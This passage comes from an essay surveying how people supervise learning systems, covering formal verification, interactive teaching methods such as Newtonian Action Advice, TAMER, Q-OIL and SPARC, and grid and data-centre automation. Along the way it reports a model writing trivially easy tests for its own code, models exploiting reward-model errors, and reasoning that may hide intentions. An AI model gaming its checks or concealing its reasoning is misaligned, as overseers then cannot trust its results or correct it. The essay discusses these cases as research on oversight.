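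For a famous theorem, people agreed on the statement long ago. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that when Claude wrote a Lean proof of that theorem, a program confirmed that its statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. New software has no agreed statement to check against. In the project described in Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human labour went into statements and definitions, which people had to review over dozens of iterations. A cryptographic protocol can require them to audit a thousand lines of Lean, though Succinct still found this significantly easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the main constraint becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions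 to make.

A proof may also concern something other than the system that runs. FlashProve, a tool that Anthropic built with outside collaborators, proves that a particular language model produced a particular reply. The paper, the Lean protocol and the working code are three separate versions of it, and its developers do not promise that they all match (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). In another case, a formally verified cryptographic library produced wrong outputs because of a bug in one of its components. Symbolic Software, a critic of the library's maker, describes the failure in *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), but the maker blames the component and not the library.

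For a policy that steers aircraft, the statement to be proved might be that any two aircraft stay five nautical miles apart in winds of up to 60 knots. A small decision tree makes this easier to prove because a program can check each path through the tree, and Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER with such verification in mind. The people approving the policy would still have to judge whether five miles and 60 knots are the right figures, and whether the simulated aircraft turn as slowly as real ones. If real aircraft turn more slowly, they may come too close even though the proof is valid. Engineers and experienced controllers can spend weeks examining these assumptions before the system goes into use, but they can't spend that long on each heading the policy chooses.

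### When a correct result also needs a reason

These checks don't have to reveal why the system acted as it did. A translator may construct an argument that the solver never used, and a proof that a heading is safe doesn't explain why the system preferred it to twenty other safe headings. Critics could object that a supervisor who approves such a result does not really understand what the system is doing.

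Kirchner and colleagues reply that correctness matters more than understanding, especially when the stakes are high. This is convincing if the check covers everything that matters. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, the hypothesis is true however Claude found the proof, and two aircraft that stay far enough apart won't collide, whatever the system's reason for turning one of them.

The case for checking only the result is less convincing if the check leaves something out. The trivially easy tests that Farquhar and colleagues' model wrote for its own code would have passed any check for correctness. Reviewers would have seen the problem at once if they had known that the model chose those tests because its code could pass them. Without knowing the reason, they could still have caught the problem by checking whether the tests covered the task, but only if someone had thought of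 that requirement. Knowing the reason therefore matters most where designers cannot list in advance what would make a result unacceptable.

Reasons also help a supervisor predict what the system will do in cases nobody has checked. A controller who has checked fifty headings and found them safe has evidence about those fifty situations. If the controller also knows that the system always turns the slower aircraft behind the faster one, they can work out what it will do in the next situation.

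Separating the solution from the translation may help preserve evidence about the solver's reasons. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's reasoning to look clear could make it more likely to hide its intentions. If developers train only the translator for clarity, they can still search the solver's rough work for signs of a bad motive. That evidence is incomplete because, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc point out, a model's written reasoning can omit factors that influenced its answer.

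## Interactive machine learning: teaching a policy as it learns

In *interactive machine learning*, a person watches the training and gives feedback throughout, so they may notice and correct unwanted behaviour much earlier than if they checked only the system's finished result.

In ordinary machine learning, specialists collect data, train a model in one long pass and show the results to people who know the subject. The next version may differ in many ways, so those people can't easily tell what their comments changed. Fails and Olsen proposed an interactive alternative in *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), with a tool called Crayons for building camera-based interfaces. The user paints over a few pixels to show what the program should recognise, sees how it classifies the rest of the picture, and paints again to correct its mistakes. Wondimu, Visser and Buche (2022), in *Interactive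 Machine Learning*, trace the idea back to query learning, in which an algorithm identifies an unknown concept from the answers to its queries.

Policies are harder to teach than image classifiers because the harm from a poor action may appear only many steps later, whereas a misclassified pixel is visible at once.

### Kinds of input and their costs

An air traffic controller could teach a system in at least five ways:

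| Input | Example | What the learner can infer | What the teacher needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The controller solves a conflict by hand | A whole solution, but not which details matter | The skill to do the task |
| Rating | "Good" or "bad" after a turn | Whether the turn was acceptable, but not what would have been better | Constant attention and the ability to judge a result |
| Action advice | "Turn left" | What to do in this situation | A good answer in time to use it |
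| Intervention | The controller takes over, then hands back control | That something was going badly, and one way to recover | Alertness and the skill to recover |
| Preference | The controller picks the better of two recorded runs | Which run was better, but not why or by how much | Time to watch both |

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that raters don't need to know how to solve a problem, because they only have to assess what the system did. But each rating carries little information. A thumbs-up is one of two possible answers, while a demonstration of ten key presses with four controls is one of 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, possible sequences.

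In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons tested whether giving demonstrations is tiring, with 144 people recruited online. Half worked on landing a simulated spacecraft and half on captioning images. In the landing task, each person flew the craft, gave videos of landings a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, chose the better of two videos, and marked the best part of a video with a slider.

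People were more confident in their demonstrations and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings than in their other answers. Choosing between two videos took longer than either, and marking the best part took longest and was the most frustrating. However, people reacted more slowly to a colour change on the screen while demonstrating than while giving ratings, which suggests that flying took more attention than it seemed to. The landing task was also simple enough for newcomers to attempt after a little practice. Koppol and colleagues did not train a policy on the answers, so the input people found easiest may not be the one that trains the best policy.

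Better tools can help people give preferences faster. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts gave 86.7 per cent more preferences in the same time with an interface for comparing groups of behaviours than with one that showed pairs. The group interface produced the better policy in seven of the ten sessions. If the two interfaces were equally good, one or the other would still win at least seven sessions by chance about a third of the time.

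### Faster learning or the teacher's way

People may take part in training to help the system reach a high return sooner. Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, combines demonstrations, interventions and ratings with reinforcement learning, mainly so that simulated drones and other systems need less practice. People may also take part to get the task done the way a particular person wants.

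*Reward shaping*, which adds extra reward to guide a learner, shows how far apart these aims can be. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a form that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The designers give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and add this reward for moving from *s* to *s′*:

*F* = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

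Over a whole run, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel out. If the potential is zero at the end, the extra return is −Φ(*start*), whatever route the system took.

On the grid with the diagonal passage, if the potential is minus the number of ordinary steps left and there is no discounting, each ordinary step towards the goal earns an extra 1 and the diagonal step earns an extra 2. The learner gets useful feedback immediately instead of first having to reach the goal by chance. But every complete route gains 10 in total, so the natural routes rise from −10 to 0 and the diagonal ones from −9 to 1, which leaves the diagonal routes still ahead by 1. A person who wanted the natural route would have helped the system learn faster without getting that route.

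*Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening, 2018) describes how a learned policy could come to seem foreign to the person teaching it. Researchers usually fix the reward before teaching begins. The teacher's input leads the learner to good states early, so its policy follows the instructions at first. But training continues to maximise the reward and may eventually produce a higher-reward policy that is "very alien to a human mind". The teacher then feels ignored and powerless.

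The argument assumes that a different policy earns more reward than the taught one, that the learner explores enough to find it, and that the teacher's influence is too weak to prevent the change. Krening presents drift as a possibility but did not measure it. In a similar case, the Diplomacy agent began by imitating people and moved away from human play during self-play, although nobody was teaching it at the time. If all three assumptions hold, more training increases the drift, so a demonstration after an hour of teaching is poor evidence of how the finished policy will behave.

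### How Newtonian Action Advice works

Krening's answer was to let advice override the learner. Newtonian Action Advice treats an instruction like a push on a moving object. The system keeps going in the advised direction until "friction" ends the effect after a set number of steps, *S*. At each step it does the following:

1. It checks for new advice. If there is any, it stores the advice for the current state, replacing any earlier instruction there.
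2. While the advice lasts, it takes the advised action and stores the same instruction for any state on the way that has none.
3. Once the advice has run out, it follows the stored instruction for its current state. If there is none, ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action.
4. It updates its reward estimates from the result.

Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) on a four-by-four grid and has to reach (3, 3), with *S* set to 3:

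| Step | Position | Teacher says | Instruction stored for this position | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | "Right" | Right | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | Nothing | Right | (2, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 0) | Nothing | Right | (3, 0) |
| 4 | (3, 0) | "Up" | Up | (3, 1) |
| 5 | (3, 1) | Nothing | Up | (3, 2) |
| 6 | (3, 2) | Nothing | Up | (3, 3) |

On the next run, the robot repeats this route without help. Suppose the teacher then decides the robot should avoid (2, 0). When the robot reaches (1, 0), the teacher says "up". This replaces the old instruction there and takes the robot to (1, 3), where it has no instruction. Reinforcement learning would choose the next move, without any experience of that square, unless the teacher says "right". With that instruction, the robot reaches the goal in six steps, as before, and will take the new route from then on.

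Designers can calculate *S*, the number of steps each instruction lasts, by multiplying the desired time between instructions by the number of steps per second. Krening suggests starting with two to eight seconds. A higher *S* saves the teacher from repeating "right" at every square, but it can also keep the agent following an instruction for too long. With a simulated teacher that gave advice at random 20 per cent of the time, the agent repeatedly walked into walls. It did well at first but ended up with a worse policy than when advice lasted only one step. A human teacher would probably have corrected it quickly.

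The main test was a game called Radiation World, in which an agent must find an injured person and take them to the exit. Two instructions, each lasting up to five steps, led the agent along the shortest route, right beside the radiation. This route took ten steps and earned a reward of 102. Four instructions led it along a safer route, which took twelve steps and earned 100. Training only for reward would favour the shorter route. With the advice stored, the agent kept to the safer one, although it earned about 2 per cent less.

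### Advice against critique

Krening compared this method with Policy Shaping, which learns from a teacher's praise and criticism. Earlier systems added such comments to the reward. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021), people stop commenting once the agent has learned the task, which in those systems would make a correct action seem to lose value. Policy Shaping instead treats a comment as evidence about which action is right in that state, and combines it with what the agent has learned from the reward.

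In simulations, the advice agent learned faster with input 20 per cent of the time than Policy Shaping did with input 98 per cent of the time. But the advice agent's input was more informative, because "left" picks out one of four directions while "bad" only rules one out.

Twenty-four people, none of them machine-learning experts, then trained both agents by voice, half starting with each. They directed the advice agent with a vocabulary of four words. For the Policy Shaping agent they could comment freely, for example "Good job" or "You're wasting time", and software classified each remark as positive or negative. They stopped when they were satisfied or wanted to give up, then rated each agent from 0 to 10.

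People rated the advice agent significantly better than the critique agent on all five measures, finding it less frustrating, more intelligent, quicker to respond, clearer in how it used their input, and better at doing the task as they intended. It also took less time to train, needed fewer steps per run and earned more reward, although people gave the two agents about the same amount of input. One participant felt "powerless to direct future actions" when limited to critique (Feigh and Krening, 2018, *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning*).

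The agents in this comparison differed in the kind of input they took, how reliably they obeyed and how long an instruction lasted. Software trained on film reviews also processed the critique and may have misread some remarks. Feigh and Krening therefore ran a second study with 24 people and four versions of an advice agent, all based on the same learning algorithm. People had the best experience when the agent followed advice immediately and kept following it for five steps. A two-second delay was the most frustrating change. How promptly an agent follows advice therefore seems to matter even when the kind of input stays the same.

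In both studies, people could see the whole game, which did not change, and they usually knew the best solution. *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, by Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues, repeated the comparison in mazes that people could see only in part, first with 24 participants and then with 30 in a maze with a water hazard. Advice that lasted one step now earned the most reward, though people still found the five-step agent's behaviour the clearest. The five-step agent used a different learning algorithm from the others, so the length of the advice may not explain the difference. People now found the two-second delay acceptable, and it caused the least frustration in the maze with the hazard, perhaps because they needed time to decide.

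An agent that followed advice only 60 per cent of the time received the worst ratings in both mazes. Yet in the maze without the hazard, it was the only agent that people did not advise less in the second half of the session. The decline with the other agents suggests that people became tired or lost interest. An obedient system is pleasant to teach, but its teacher may stop watching it closely. People also had little reason to want disobedience in these games, because their advice was usually sensible. The ratings don't show how they would feel about an agent that refused an instruction to walk into the water.

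### Ratings and preferences in place of a reward

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) has no fixed reward, as *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) explains, so the agent cannot drift towards one. A person watches the agent and rates its actions. The agent learns to predict these ratings and chooses the action it expects the person to rate highest. Like MONA, TAMER optimises one step at a time and relies on the person to consider what will follow.

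The quality of the policy then depends entirely on the ratings. These arrive late. If an agent acts ten times a second and a person takes 0.8 seconds to respond, the rating belongs to an action eight steps earlier. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that small changes in the assumed delay had a large effect on Deep TAMER, a version of TAMER that uses neural networks. They also describe evidence that ratings depend on how well the agent is currently doing. A teacher who has just watched ten crashes may praise a clumsy landing, but not praise a similar one a few minutes later, once the agent has improved.

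*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) addresses such changes by converting ratings given within a short time window into preferences. If a teacher rates two actions 6 and 4 early on, then rates two later actions 3 and 1 by a stricter standard, the method uses only the order within each pair. It builds on GUIDE, which trains a model of the teacher's feedback so that learning can continue after the teacher leaves. This saves the teacher effort, but the agent then learns from predicted feedback, and nobody may notice when the predictions are wrong.

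Preference training applies the same idea to language models on a much larger scale. People compare two responses to the same request, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Developers commonly assume that people prefer response A to response B with probability 1/(1 + exp(*r<sub>B</sub>* − *r<sub>A</sub>*)), where *r<sub>A</sub>* and *r<sub>B</sub>* are the scores. A response that scores one point higher than the other thus has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. Although the reward is based on people's judgements, the language model can still depart from what they want by exploiting the reward model's errors. Preference training is also less interactive than TAMER, because raters usually judge separate pairs without seeing how their answers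 change the model. A person who later has to approve the model's output has probably never rated any of it.

### Learning from interventions

Much recent work in robotics uses interventions, in which a person watches a robot practise a task, takes over when it gets into difficulty, and then hands back control. *ReF-HIL* (2026) notes that an intervention both provides a sample of good behaviour and indicates that the person wants the robot to change what it is doing. HIL-SERL, a widely used method published in 2025, combines demonstrations and corrections with reinforcement learning but does not use this second signal explicitly.

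Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, studied when people intervene and how well. Eight participants supervised simulated robots on three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers scored each action using a separately trained estimate of the return it would lead to. People tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while rather than after a single poor action. Their corrections were worse than their own demonstrations and often failed to improve the robot's situation.

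This timing matters for supervision because people notice a robot that is stuck but may miss one that moves steadily towards a bad result. A policy that efficiently exploits a fault in its reward could look as if it is making good progress.

The study also provides some of the closest evidence for Krening's argument. In about 40,000 steps of human correction, the finished policies tended to prefer different actions from the ones people had chosen. The policies and the people both succeeded about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, so Teegavarapu and colleagues think they differed mainly in style, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. A policy can therefore learn from people and still end up doing the task differently, though the study does not show that the policy first learned their way and then moved away from it.

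The Q-OIL method uses corrections as hints about what to try. It adds a bonus to the reward for each step on which a person intervenes. If the learner passed this bonus back to earlier steps in the usual way, it would also reward the mistakes that made the person take over. Q-OIL therefore keeps two estimates of future reward, one with the bonus and one without, and uses only the second to value what comes next. As interventions become rarer, the bonus affects a smaller share of the training data and the original reward has more influence, though there is still a small term that encourages imitation of the corrections.

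The researchers report success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than other methods, with about 30 per cent less human effort. A two-armed robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in half of 30 attempts with Q-OIL, and in none with the best alternative. It poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in seven out of ten attempts with Q-OIL, compared with three out of ten with the alternative. One person supervised the training for the three one-armed tasks on a real robot, so those results may not hold for other teachers.

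*UniIntervene* (2026) reports a similar improvement on five tasks with a real robot arm. Its average success rate was 8.6 per cent higher than HIL-SERL's, with 57 per cent fewer interventions. These are good results if the aim is to learn quickly with little help. If the aim is for the robot to do the task as a particular person would, the drop in interventions could have two explanations. The robot may have learned that person's preferences, or it may still do the task differently but give them fewer reasons to step in.

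Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by success rates, so they have to ask the teachers. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) asked people to rate how well an agent complied with their intentions, how well it performed and how stressful it was to train. Its method received the best ratings overall. The paper attributes some of the reduction in stress to the policy always choosing the same action in the same situation, which prevented much of the jitter and unexpected movement.

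### How much of the policy the teacher controls

Interactive learning seems to offer both optimisation and supervisability, because the reward improves the policy while a person keeps it understandable. With Newtonian Action Advice, we can check whether the reward or the teacher's advice controls each part of the policy. After the two runs in the example, ten of the fifteen squares outside the goal have a stored instruction. The teacher gave instructions in only four of these squares, and the program copied them to the other six. The reward controls the five squares without an instruction.

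The copied instructions can outlast the teacher's reason for them. The teacher changed the route to avoid (2, 0), but the square beyond it, (3, 0), still has its old instruction. If the robot strays there, it will follow the rest of the original route. The instructions also don't record the teacher's reasons, so if the teacher avoided (2, 0) because of a puddle, the robot will keep avoiding it after the puddle has dried, unless someone corrects it. The robot may also have gathered good evidence that another action is better, but the stored advice prevents it from taking that action.

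This exact bookkeeping works only when there are few possible states. Even the air traffic steering task has so many that a stored instruction would almost never match a later situation. A practical system also has to apply advice to similar states, usually through a neural network. That makes each instruction more useful, but the program now determines which states count as similar. A controller who says "turn left" in calm weather may have also taught the system to turn left in a strong wind, and has no list to inspect to find out.

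Q-OIL gives the teacher much less lasting control, because the task reward determines most of the final policy. With TAMER, the teacher's ratings are the only source of reward, but the agent must still predict ratings for situations the teacher has never seen. A person's involvement in training is therefore weak evidence that the finished policy reflects their wishes. A supervisor also needs to know whether and where their input still affects the policy.

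### Inconsistent, tired and less skilled teachers

Many interactive methods assume that the teacher is right. Tegen, Davidsson and Persson point out that this assumption often fails in practice, especially when people have a high workload, such as when they must respond to a continuous stream of data. One remedy is to collect several answers and follow the majority. If a teacher is right 70 per cent of the time and makes independent mistakes, the majority of five answers is right about 84 per cent of the time. Newtonian Action Advice keeps only the latest answer, so one mistake can replace a good instruction. However, it also lets a teacher change their mind immediately, while waiting for a majority would delay the change.

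Averaging does not help if the mistakes have a common cause, such as fatigue or a mistaken belief, or if two teachers disagree. If two air traffic controllers prefer to turn different aircraft, a system that keeps the latest advice will change its behaviour whenever the shift changes, and one that averages their advice may follow neither consistently.

Teachers also tire, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that people give less feedback over time and that its quality declines. A silent teacher may approve, be undecided or have stopped watching. A learner that treats silence as approval will gain confidence just as supervision weakens.

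A teacher who is less skilled than the learner poses a harder problem. Methods that only imitate corrections are limited by the quality of those corrections, as *OHP-RL* (2026) notes, whereas reinforcement learning can go beyond them. Even skilled people may give poor corrections through an awkward interface. *ROVE* (2026) treats takeovers of humanoid robots as mixed in quality, and cites research in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover caused sudden jumps in the robot's movements. Ignoring the teacher's exact actions is sensible in such cases. But a learner that is free to improve on clumsy corrections can also abandon the teacher's deliberate preferences, and the two may look the same in the data.

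Designers could ask teachers whether an instruction is a lasting preference or a guess about how to reach the goal. "Keep away from the radiation" is a preference, while "go left here" may be only a guess about how to reach the exit. The system could treat the first as a fixed limit and the second as a hint to drop when it finds a better route. This would preserve more of the benefit of optimisation than obeying every instruction, but teachers would have to know which of their habits they care about, and the air traffic studies suggest that people often cannot explain their choices.

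Wondimu and colleagues cite a 2020 study which found that giving feedback could lower people's trust in a system and their estimate of its accuracy, even when the system had improved. This may be because people who correct a system see many of its mistakes. A supervisor's caution could be useful if it matches the mistakes that remain. In the experiments with Newtonian Action Advice, people reported how clearly the agent used their input, but were not tested on whether they could predict its behaviour in a new situation or recognise its errors.

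## Letting the supervisor veto, correct or choose among proposals

People who teach a policy influence its later behaviour, but they may have no say when the finished system proposes an action. Designers can give a supervisor authority at that moment by letting them veto the proposal, replace it or choose from several. The policy's mistakes are then tolerable, as long as the supervisor keeps looking for them and recognises them in time.

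### How SPARC works

Emmanuel Senft and colleagues developed SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies), a method for robots that learn while working with people. The robot announces what it is about to do. The supervisor can let the action pass, cancel it or substitute another, and the robot learns from each response. The researchers call this *supervised autonomy* because the robot acts by itself but a person can always stop an action before it happens.

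Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised autonomy for online learning in human-robot interaction*, compare SPARC's proposals to the words a phone suggests. Unlike a phone, which waits for a tap, SPARC carries out the proposed action after a short delay unless the supervisor intervenes. This corresponds to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation.

In the 2017 version, the robot looked at the object it was about to use and waited two seconds. If the supervisor did nothing, the proposed action earned a reward of 0.25. If the supervisor chose a different action, that action earned 0.5 and the proposed one earned nothing. The program did not pass later rewards back to earlier steps, so the robot learned only what its supervisor wanted in each situation.

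Inattention therefore has a lasting effect. If the robot learns slowly, one correction counts about as much as letting an action pass twice. Suppose a supervisor misses the same wrong action five times, giving it a total of 1.25. The supervisor then has to substitute the right action three times, for a total of 1.5, before the robot proposes that one instead. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that supervisors have to stay attentive throughout, because the robot learns any mistake they miss.

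### SPARC against a method with less control

Senft and colleagues had 40 people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake in six stages. A serious mistake, such as putting the spoon in the oven, ended the attempt. Each person used SPARC for three sessions and interactive reinforcement learning for three, and half started with each method. In interactive reinforcement learning, the teacher could draw the robot's attention to an object and reward or punish an action afterwards, but could not stop it.

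| | Interactive reinforcement learning | SPARC |
|---|---|---|
| Median teaching time, first session | 16.3 minutes | 9.0 minutes |
| Median teaching time, third session | 6.2 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Average workload rating | 12.9 | 9.0 |
| Failures per session with an expert teacher | 3.2 | 0 |

The first three rows compare participants on the first method they used. Only five of the 40 participants taught the whole recipe with interactive reinforcement learning, whereas 79 of the 120 SPARC sessions succeeded. When asked which robot they preferred, 38 participants chose SPARC. Half of all participants mentioned control or giving instructions as a reason, although the question did not use those words.

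The last row gives the clearest evidence for a veto. The expert, one of the researchers, followed the best possible strategy with both methods, but the robot still made mistakes under interactive reinforcement learning because the expert could respond only after it had acted.

The other results are harder to interpret. SPARC also let people command every action, while people using interactive reinforcement learning could not use guidance to move the robot around the kitchen. Both methods used the same simplified learning rule, which may have put interactive reinforcement learning at a disadvantage because it relies on rewards. Participants in the original study of interactive reinforcement learning knew more about machine learning, and only one in 13 failed.

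In the 79 successful SPARC sessions, people taught the task in 47 different ways, so the method can fit a policy to an individual supervisor. Fifteen people let the robot complete the recipe without any commands before they declared it ready. They could watch the whole policy run while still being able to stop it, which few supervisors of real systems can do.

### A robot that learned to tutor children

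In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues tried SPARC in two English primary schools. Children aged 8 to 10 played a touchscreen game in which they had to keep ten animals alive by working out what each ate. A small humanoid robot could encourage them, remind them of the rules or move an animal towards its food as a hint. The robot had 655 possible actions and used 210 numbers to describe the situation.

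A psychology PhD student supervised the robot from a tablet while it worked with 25 children. She did not know how the learning algorithm worked or what the researchers expected. When she chose an action, she could mark the features that made it appropriate, such as a particular animal's energy. The robot then compared new situations on those features alone, which let it learn from few examples. Afterwards it worked unsupervised with another 25 children, and a third group of 25 had a robot that gave no help during the game.

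On its own, the robot used only actions that the teacher had demonstrated, at similar moments but in different proportions. Children found more of the correct links between animals and food with either active robot than with the passive one, but they did not learn measurably more. In tests, children who had played with the supervised robot gained about 11 per cent of the knowledge they had lacked, compared with 14 per cent for the unsupervised robot and 12 per cent for the passive one. Senft and colleagues note that a random policy might have worked as well as the taught one.

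The researchers had expected the teacher to accept more suggestions and reject fewer as the robot improved. Neither number changed significantly over the 25 sessions. In the first minute of one game with the 23rd child, the robot made eight suggestions. The teacher accepted two, replaced two with hints and told the robot to wait after the other four.

Her diary helps explain this. In the third session, she was cancelling everything to avoid inappropriate suggestions. In the 13th, she wrote that the "robot was often suggesting good things but I was auto-skipping them". She found the work easier with practice, but still tended to block suggestions she considered valid.

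A veto can therefore become as automatic as approval. Each cancelled suggestion earned a negative reward, so by skipping suggestions the teacher may also have trained the robot against some good ones. Senft and colleagues attribute her reaction mainly to the robot making suggestions too often for her to evaluate them all. The study had only one teacher, so it cannot show how common this reaction is.

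*LEADOR* (2021) describes a second SPARC study, in which a fitness instructor taught a robot to coach people. It reports that the taught robot behaved better on its own than a robot following rules of thumb based on expert advice. When the researchers changed the exercise programme during the teaching phase, the instructor taught the robot to handle the new part.

SPARC suits decisions that can wait a few seconds. In *From Evaluating to Teaching*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues give the example of a car that detects an obstacle. It may not have time to wait for approval before braking hard, but braking hard for no reason is dangerous too.

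### A choice of plans for the Dutch grid

Grid operators often have more time. At TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, they check each evening whether any line is likely to carry too much power the next day. If so, they can reroute power by changing how lines connect inside substations. This costs much less than paying power stations to change their output, but there are far too many possible combinations for a person to explore.

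GridOptions searches these combinations. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe the first version, which covered nine substations:

1. The program estimates the load on the lines for every permitted layout of the substations throughout the next day, both in normal operation and after the failure of any one component.
2. It keeps layouts that stay within safe limits for as long as possible.
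3. It finds the best sequence of layouts for the day, counting both the load on the lines and the complexity of the plan, such as how often operators would have to switch. It repeats this search with many different weights for each aim.
4. It groups the resulting plans by the substations they use, and selects 20 to 30 that are good in different ways.
5. It recalculates the selected plans with the more accurate simulator that operators already use.

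The weights matter because a better plan for the lines may be a worse one for the people who carry it out. Suppose three plans load the busiest line to 98, 92 and 88 per cent of its limit, and need one, three and seven switching operations. If each operation counts as much as *w* percentage points of load, their total costs are

98 + *w*, 92 + 3*w* and 88 + 7*w*.

The seven-step plan is best if *w* is below 1, the three-step plan if *w* is between 1 and 3, and the one-step plan if *w* is above 3. A system with a fixed *w* would recommend only one plan, without showing the trade-off. GridOptions tries many weights and can show all three plans, so an operator who knows that the control room will be short-staffed tomorrow can choose the simplest.

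Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent, and that the tool's plans are significantly better than the ones operators usually consider. But a varied set of new plans every day risked overloading the operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they use it. Calculating new plans also took too long. The first deployment therefore used a fixed shortlist, which the developers would update about once a month after reviewing new plans with the operators.

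With a shortlist, people can do much of the supervision in advance, when they have time to study each plan properly. Operators in the control room then only have to decide which familiar plan suits the day. However, the best plan for an unusual day may not be on the list.

### The evaluation with eight operators

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. Each completed a guided task with 11 parts and a questionnaire about trust. Three of them later carried out further tasks and rated the tool's usability and their workload. All scores run from 0 to 100:

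| Measure | Score | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the guided task | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0 | 3 |

The two best scores are the least informative. The researchers chose two of the three operators because they had excelled at the guided task, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the ratings. A workload of zero also suggests that the tasks were easy. Operators might rate the tool differently during a busy shift.

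A trust score of 69 is not necessarily a weakness. The questionnaire covered the operators' willingness to use this tool every day, but also their trust in AI decision tools in general, which they had little experience with. Viebahn and colleagues expect people with less trust to check a system more, at least when they have time. A higher score could mean that operators had found the tool reliable or that they had stopped checking it.

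The researchers also recorded how the three operators worked. The operators compared the plans in a summary table, opened detailed figures for the most promising ones and usually finished by viewing the exact switching operations. Sometimes they skipped this last step because they already knew the operations. This was probably a sensible use of experience, but they would not have caught an unexpected change to the plan at that step.

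Operators could find and compare good plans in the test, but the tool never recommended a poor one, so the results don't show whether operators would reject a bad plan. Viebahn and colleagues suggest testing this next.

### Systems that no longer ask for approval

Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss high-voltage grid, no longer has operators approve each action taken by one of its tools. Supply and demand on a grid have to match at all times, so the company buys control energy to correct any difference. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* describes a system that forecasts the difference, selects the cheapest suitable energy and activates it automatically, while operators keep an overview.

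The Optimizer started in May 2024 as an advisory tool. Swissgrid says operators were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. The company brought in interns to help operators use it more. Swissgrid then turned the tool into an autopilot, which began operating in May 2025. Operators still check the results regularly, but the system no longer waits for them before it acts.

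By November 2025, the Optimizer was responsible for 96 per cent of activations, according to Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025). Its average forecast error was 37 per cent lower than the operators', and Swissgrid projected that annual costs would fall from 256 million to 198 million euros. Actual costs also fell. Swissgrid (2026) credits better procurement as well as the Optimizer, and a Swissgrid media release (2026) mentions improved forecasts of solar power.

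The savings come partly from behaviour that a supervisor might have vetoed. The Optimizer orders about 26 per cent more of the cheaper energy in advance than operators did, and so needs about 28 per cent less of the expensive kind that responds automatically. When its forecast is wrong, it has to order energy in the opposite direction, and this happens about 10 per cent more than under human control. Swissgrid calls this approach the "riskier, but economically optimal path". An operator who saw only one such reversal could reasonably take it for a mistake.

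Google had made a similar change years earlier. In 2016, it introduced a system that advised its data centre operators on cooling. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports savings of around 40 per cent while managers still decided whether to follow each recommendation. DeepMind's own account, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), says that operators learned useful practices from the advice but found that carrying it out took too much effort and supervision. The operators asked whether the system could achieve similar savings without that work.

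By 2018, the system was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it predicted the effects of possible actions, discarded those with uncertain predictions and chose the most efficient of the rest. It checked the chosen action against safety limits set by the operators, and a separate control system at the data centre checked it again. Operators did not approve each update, which would have meant 288 decisions a day, but they could switch the AI off at any time and return to ordinary automatic rules.

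When direct control launched, energy efficiency was 12 per cent better than before, and nine months later it was about 30 per cent better. Gamble and Gao say they deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings as a result. Within that range, it still surprised the operators, for example by using winter weather to make the cooling water colder than usual. The operators did not have to anticipate or approve this, because they had already decided which conditions were safe.

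Both companies dropped individual approval because it took too much work, which doesn't show that it was unnecessary. The change was also easier for them because they can recover from mistakes. Swissgrid can usually correct an order for too much energy, at a cost, and a data centre can return to its old cooling rules. An air traffic controller, however, may have no time to correct a wrong heading, and an automatic check of the distance between aircraft would catch only the dangers its designers included.

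Limits also need attention when conditions change, so operators who no longer approve individual actions still have to notice when the system's assumptions stop holding. In January 2026, Switzerland introduced new prices that encourage electricity companies to help balance the grid. Swissgrid had warned that the Optimizer could not anticipate the companies' reactions from its two years of historical data, so the Optimizer and the companies might both correct the same shortage and produce a surplus. Swissgrid's preparations included combining several forecasting models, adding alarms and training staff.

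### When approval becomes a formality

A supervisor who approves every proposal adds delay without adding safety. Supervisors may do this because they lack the time to check. Even with plenty of time, they may do it out of habit, since checks on a reliable system almost never find a problem.

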